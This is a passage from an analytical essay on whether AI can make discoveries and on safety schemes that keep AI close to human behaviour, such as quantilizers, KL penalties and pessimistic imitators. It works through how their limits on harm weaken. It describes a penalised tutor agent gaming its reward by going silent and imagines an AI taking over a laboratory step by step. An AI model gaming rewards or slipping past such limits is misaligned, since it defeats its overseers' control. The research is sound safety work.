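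Success in mathematics might be due to fast checking or, as Georgescu and Narayanamurti suggest, partly to unusually good documentation. The proofs alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Jaffe and Sherburn's variation with the scores withheld is more informative, because it removed feedback without changing the model's knowledge of the literature. Efficiency fell by about half, which suggests that feedback matters a great deal.

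Collins and Thorne would probably reply that mathematics is a special case. They expect machines to add knowledge in fields such as molecular biology, their example, where experts agree so completely on procedures that research consists of solving set puzzles. Proving the Riemann hypothesis fits this description in one respect, since mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. But they had not agreed on how to find this one. Collins and Thorne also write that models fail when people ask new kinds of questions that the written record does not discuss. The proofs contradict that claim if it covers any problem whose solution requires new ideas, but it may still be true if it covers only questions that nobody has posed.

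### Whether discovery requires human judgement

Some philosophers argue that AI systems cannot make discoveries, whatever they produce, because they lack competence in a field, awareness of their own strengths and weaknesses, or general knowledge of the subject. Duede and Friedman reply in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that discovery does not require these traits, even though they are features of human discovery.

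The case for such requirements starts from two examples. In 1974 Chinese farmers digging a well hit fragments of the Terracotta Army, and most people would say they found it but did not make a scientific discovery. In 2004 palaeontologists found Tiktaalik, a fossil with features of both fish and land animals, after years of searching where they expected such an animal to be. That was a scientific discovery, and the obvious difference is that the palaeontologists knew what they were doing.

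Duede and Friedman answer with the example of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student monitoring the paper charts from a new radio telescope, she noticed some recurring "scruff" from one patch of sky. She could not explain it, and learned only later that it came from a pulsar, a kind of star then unknown. She plainly made a discovery, so Duede and Friedman conclude that a discoverer does not need expert competence.

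Bell Burnell's case shows that a scientist can make a discovery without some kinds of expertise, but it doesn't settle whether one can do so without judgement. She had no theory of pulsars, but she had helped to build the telescope and had read a great length of its charts, so she knew very well what ordinary interference looked like and was able to notice what mattered.

Duede and Friedman propose that a discovery either reveals a gap in what people know or bridges one. The discoveries of X-rays and pulsars revealed gaps, while the discovery of the fossil Tiktaalik bridged one. AI systems also bridged gaps when they predicted the shapes of proteins and found better ways to pack items into bins. By this definition, the proofs of 2026 were discoveries, whether or not the systems that produced them had anything like a mathematician's understanding.

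It is easier to use the definition to decide who deserves credit than to determine what models can do. In the AI successes that Duede and Friedman list under bridging, people had already stated the problem. To reveal a gap, a system has to decide which oddities are worth investigating. Bell Burnell had to tell an unknown star from a fault in her equipment, and GPT-6 Astra failed at a simpler version of this when it mistook its own token limit for a finding.

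## What the gap means for AI kept close to human behaviour

A system that can try many things and check the results may make discoveries without reasoning as people do. But in some safety proposals, the only reason to trust an AI is that it stays close to what people do. If a human-like prior gives almost no probability to the steps behind a discovery, such an AI must either do without the discovery or move away from the prior.

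### Limits on harm and success

A quantilizer samples from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution D, so its probability of choosing action a, Q(a), is at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D) / q.

Adding up the probabilities of only those actions that succeed at some task gives

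chance of success under Q ≤ p/q,

where p is the chance of success under D. The quantilizer reaches this second limit only if its score ranks the successful actions above the others.

Jessica Taylor proved the limit on harm in the paper that introduced quantilizers. According to MIRI's summary, a system that picks from the top 10% of actions causes at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as following D would, and no other strategy with the same limit does better at its task.

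We can roughly estimate how much protection this gives. About 100 billion people have lived, and none has gained total control over humanity. If their lives were independent trials, we could be 95% confident that the chance of gaining such control is below about 3 in 100 billion per life. A quantilizer that chose among whole human lives with q at one in a million would then gain control with a probability of at most 3 in 100,000. With q at 10⁻²⁰, the limit would be 3 billion, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even the limit of 3 in 100,000 is optimistic, because most of those people never had the means to try.

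The limit on harm also depends on an assumption about what the score leaves out. Carey shows that if an action can be better or worse than its score by any amount, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. Suppose half the chemists in a laboratory cut corners and the other half quietly clean up after them. The laboratory is safe on average, but a quantilizer that favours fast work would copy the chemists who cut corners and leave out the ones who clean up.

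In Carey's three small experiments, quantilizers always beat systems that maximised a flawed score. The quantilizers clearly improved on plain imitation only for a simulated hopping robot, with q at 0.01.

### A discovery with twenty choices

Suppose a discovery depends on 20 choices that nobody wrote down, such as which compound to add next or whether to repeat a run. For simplicity, assume the choices are independent and only one sequence works. Suppose also that a distribution containing the discoverer's process gets each choice right half the time, while one learned from published results alone gets each right a tenth of the time.

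| | Contains the process | Learned from results alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all 20 right (p) | (1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million | (1/10)²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ |
| Limit on success when q is one in a million | 95% | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| q needed to raise that limit to 95% | 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| Limit on harm at that q, relative to D | 10⁶ times | about 10²⁰ times |
| Average number of complete plans tried per success | about a million | 10²⁰ |
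| Average number of tries if each choice can be checked | 40 | 200 |

With q at one in a million, both systems have the same limit on harm, but one can nearly always make the discovery and the other practically never can. An operator could fix the second system by shrinking q to 10⁻²⁰, but that would remove any useful limit on harm.

*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives a small example of the same problem. A person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't use the person's method. When it learns to imitate the person, it usually fills in the grid wrongly. A quantilizer built on that imitation will rarely solve a puzzle unless q is tiny, even though the AI could solve it by its own method.

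A small q also takes a lot of computation. The obvious way to build a quantilizer is to sample about 1/q plans from a model of human text and keep the best, which here means generating a million plans for each one used. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that the method gains little, because whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful than the underlying model also makes it more dangerous. If the model is writing as a capable biologist, taking the best of many samples might produce that biologist's best work. It might also produce the work of a biologist more capable than any who has lived, or of a deceptive AI posing as one.

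### Checking one choice at a time

A system needs far fewer tries if a checker can judge each choice separately. If it gets each choice right a tenth of the time, it needs 10 tries per choice on average, or about 200 for all 20 choices, instead of 10²⁰ tries at a complete plan.

But checking each step does not make the finished plan more typical of people. If a tenth of the options at a step are right, accepting only those is equivalent to quantilizing with q at 0.1, which can make a choice up to 10 times as likely as it was before the check. Over 20 such steps, a plan can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely. The worst case is a harmful plan that passes every check, such as a synthesis that gives the right product at each stage while an explosive by-product builds up. If chemists almost never take that route, their safety record is no evidence that it is safe.

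An operator could cap the overall factor at a million by allowing a factor of only about 2 at each step, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The system that learned from results alone could then get each choice right at most 20% of the time, and all 20 right with a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁴, the same limit as before. Checking saves a great deal of computing, but it doesn't remove the tradeoff between success and the limit on harm.

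The worst case is too pessimistic for some kinds of harm. If each choice does its own damage regardless of the others, like wasting a reagent or breaking a flask, the total expected damage rises at most tenfold, because damage from the steps adds up rather than multiplying. The factor of 10²⁰ applies to harm that depends on the whole sequence, such as a system gradually gaining control of a laboratory through steps that each look harmless. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly.

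### Why the true odds may be better

The figure of 10⁻²⁰ assumes only one route to the discovery. Other routes raise p, but their length matters much more than their number. Raising p to one in a million would take 100 trillion different routes of 20 choices, or a single route of six. The American group reached high Qs in glass by an entirely different method, which suggests that alternative routes are sometimes available.

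Real choices are not independent either. Once Krebs had noticed the effect of ornithine, it was natural to test its chemical relatives and to try smaller amounts. Suppose one scientist in 1,000 has the main idea and therefore gets each choice right 90% of the time. These scientists alone raise p to at least

0.001 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

A quantilizer with q set to 1 in 10,000 could then succeed almost every time, with harm at most 10,000 times that of D. A model would benefit from this only if it had learned to reason as one such scientist throughout, rather than switching between scientists from one choice to the next.

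A distribution learned from current text may also include delegation to AI agents. One old objection to systems that settle for good results is that they might build another system that maximises. MIRI's answer was that a quantilizer would avoid this if such a step was very unlikely under D. That was reasonable in 2015, but many scientists now hand parts of their research to AI agents. Delegation would therefore be normal in a model of their behaviour. It could replace several of the 20 choices and so raise p. But the agent's later actions would not be human behaviour, so the long human safety record would be little guide to whether they were safe.

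Reasoning traces in a base model's training text, as in Olmo 3's, have a similar effect, because they may supply steps that published papers omit. When another model wrote the traces, however, the resulting distribution partly reflects how models reason. It may have a higher p than a purely human one, but there is less reason to trust it.

### Penalties for departing from an imitator

An author at Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer in practice an open problem. Developers more often use reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from a base policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. It is the average of ln(π(a)/D(a)) over the actions a that the new policy π takes, where D is the base policy.

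*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best balances reward against this penalty:

π(a) ∝ D(a) · exp(R(a)/β),

where R(a) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy therefore multiplies the base policy's probabilities and never creates an action that had none. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the base policy as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

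Making an event of probability p almost certain requires a KL divergence of about ln(1/p) nats. In the example, the discovery would require about 14 nats for the distribution that contains the process and 46 for the one learned from results alone. But the divergence is an average, so a policy can take a very unlikely action on some occasions and behave normally on the rest. With a limit of 20 nats, it could make an event of probability 10⁻²⁰ happen about 45% of the time. The same is true of a disaster, so a KL limit can protect much less well against rare events than a quantilizer does. In practice, training would have to find the event first, which it almost never would without feedback on individual steps.

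Cohen and colleagues found a further weakness that arises because the base policy is only a model of the people it imitates. Imitation training strongly discourages a model from giving low probability to things people do, but it is less effective at reducing the probability of things they never do to zero. If people never take some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time, a policy that also takes it 1% of the time incurs no penalty.

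The problem is worse in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable account of human behaviour and halves an account's weight for each extra bit needed to write it as a program. For any account of how people act, there is another in which they act the same way until some new event, then do whatever earns the most reward. Human data from before the event cannot distinguish the two. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, a policy that switches to pure reward-seeking diverges from the imitator by about 69 nats in total, however long the new behaviour lasts. A policy that diverged by only 0.01 nats per token would reach that total in about 7,000 tokens. More human data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

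Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. Mixtral-8x7B served as the base policy and also wrote the student's replies. The agent earned more reward when those replies sounded more positive. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and an empty reply counted as neutral. With 10 nats, it stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the base policy's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent. Making the conversations longer without raising the budget did not make silence less common.

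The experiment supports the claim that a penalised agent can switch, with little penalty, to simple behaviour that people rarely show. It does not show that an advanced system would find a catastrophic strategy, and silence itself is not dangerous. Given this result and the gap in the corpus, a human-like prior may give too little probability to complicated reasoning that people used but never wrote down, and too much to simple behaviour they would never choose. Raising the budget enough to allow the reasoning could allow the simple behaviour first. In these examples, silence used no more than 20 nats of the budget, and the discovery would use 46.

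### Asking for help and other safeguards

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it. If three models assign an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0.1%, the imitator uses 0.1%. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the set includes the true model, the imitator is no more likely than the trusted people to take any given action, so a penalty for departing from the imitator is at least as strict as a penalty for departing from the people. The chance of asking for help falls towards zero over time.

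Such a system would probably ask for help with exactly the choices that nobody wrote down, because plausible models would disagree most about them. It could then learn some unwritten reasoning from the answers, if someone knew them. Nobody would know the answers for a new discovery, although an experienced scientist might still guess better than the system. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to build a good approximation of this imitator.

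Two proposals from 2026 don't rely on imitation in the same way. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) penalises departures from an action already known to be safe. The system subtracts a multiple of the overseers' warning score from each action's expected value. If no action is worth more than 10 points above the safe one, and every harmful action gets a warning score of at least 0.5, a multiple of 20 prevents harm. But a sound, unfamiliar experiment with a warning score of 0.5 would also lose 10 points, so the system would not try it either. How much the system could discover would depend on how well overseers can tell unfamiliar experiments from dangerous ones, which takes research judgement.

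*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes using an honest predictor as a guardrail. Its simplest safety argument assumes that the predictor becomes accurate with enough computing power, and that a guardrail based on an ideal predictor would keep whole courses of action safe. Neither assumption requires the system to reason like a person. But the predictor would have to foresee the effects of actions that nobody has tried, which is difficult.

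### When reinforcement learning supplies the process

A model can learn the missing choices through reinforcement learning, without a human example, but its behaviour is no longer a sample of human behaviour. The argument that an imitator is safe because no human has ever taken over the world doesn't apply to a system that learned its methods from rewards.

Some protection may remain if training changes the model only a little. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to make models reliable at solutions they could already find within a few hundred attempts, so it typically raises the probability of a solution by a few hundredfold at most. But this estimate is for solutions to test problems, not harmful actions, and these increases can multiply over a long project.

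A developer could also treat the trained model as the new trusted distribution and build a quantilizer on it. The limit on harm would still hold, but the developer would have to estimate the model's expected harm from tests, without a long human record. If the developer will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and q is one in a million, the model must cause disasters less than once in a billion runs. The developer would need about 3 billion runs without a disaster to be 95% confident of that. With q at 0.1, about 30,000 runs would be enough. A capable model that needs little selection is therefore much easier to test, if it behaves the same way in tests as in use.

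Recording more of how people make discoveries would raise p while keeping the distribution human. In the example, getting each choice right half the time instead of a tenth of the time reduces the necessary harm factor from 10²⁰ to a million. Records of old discoveries would help this much only if new discoveries required similar choices.
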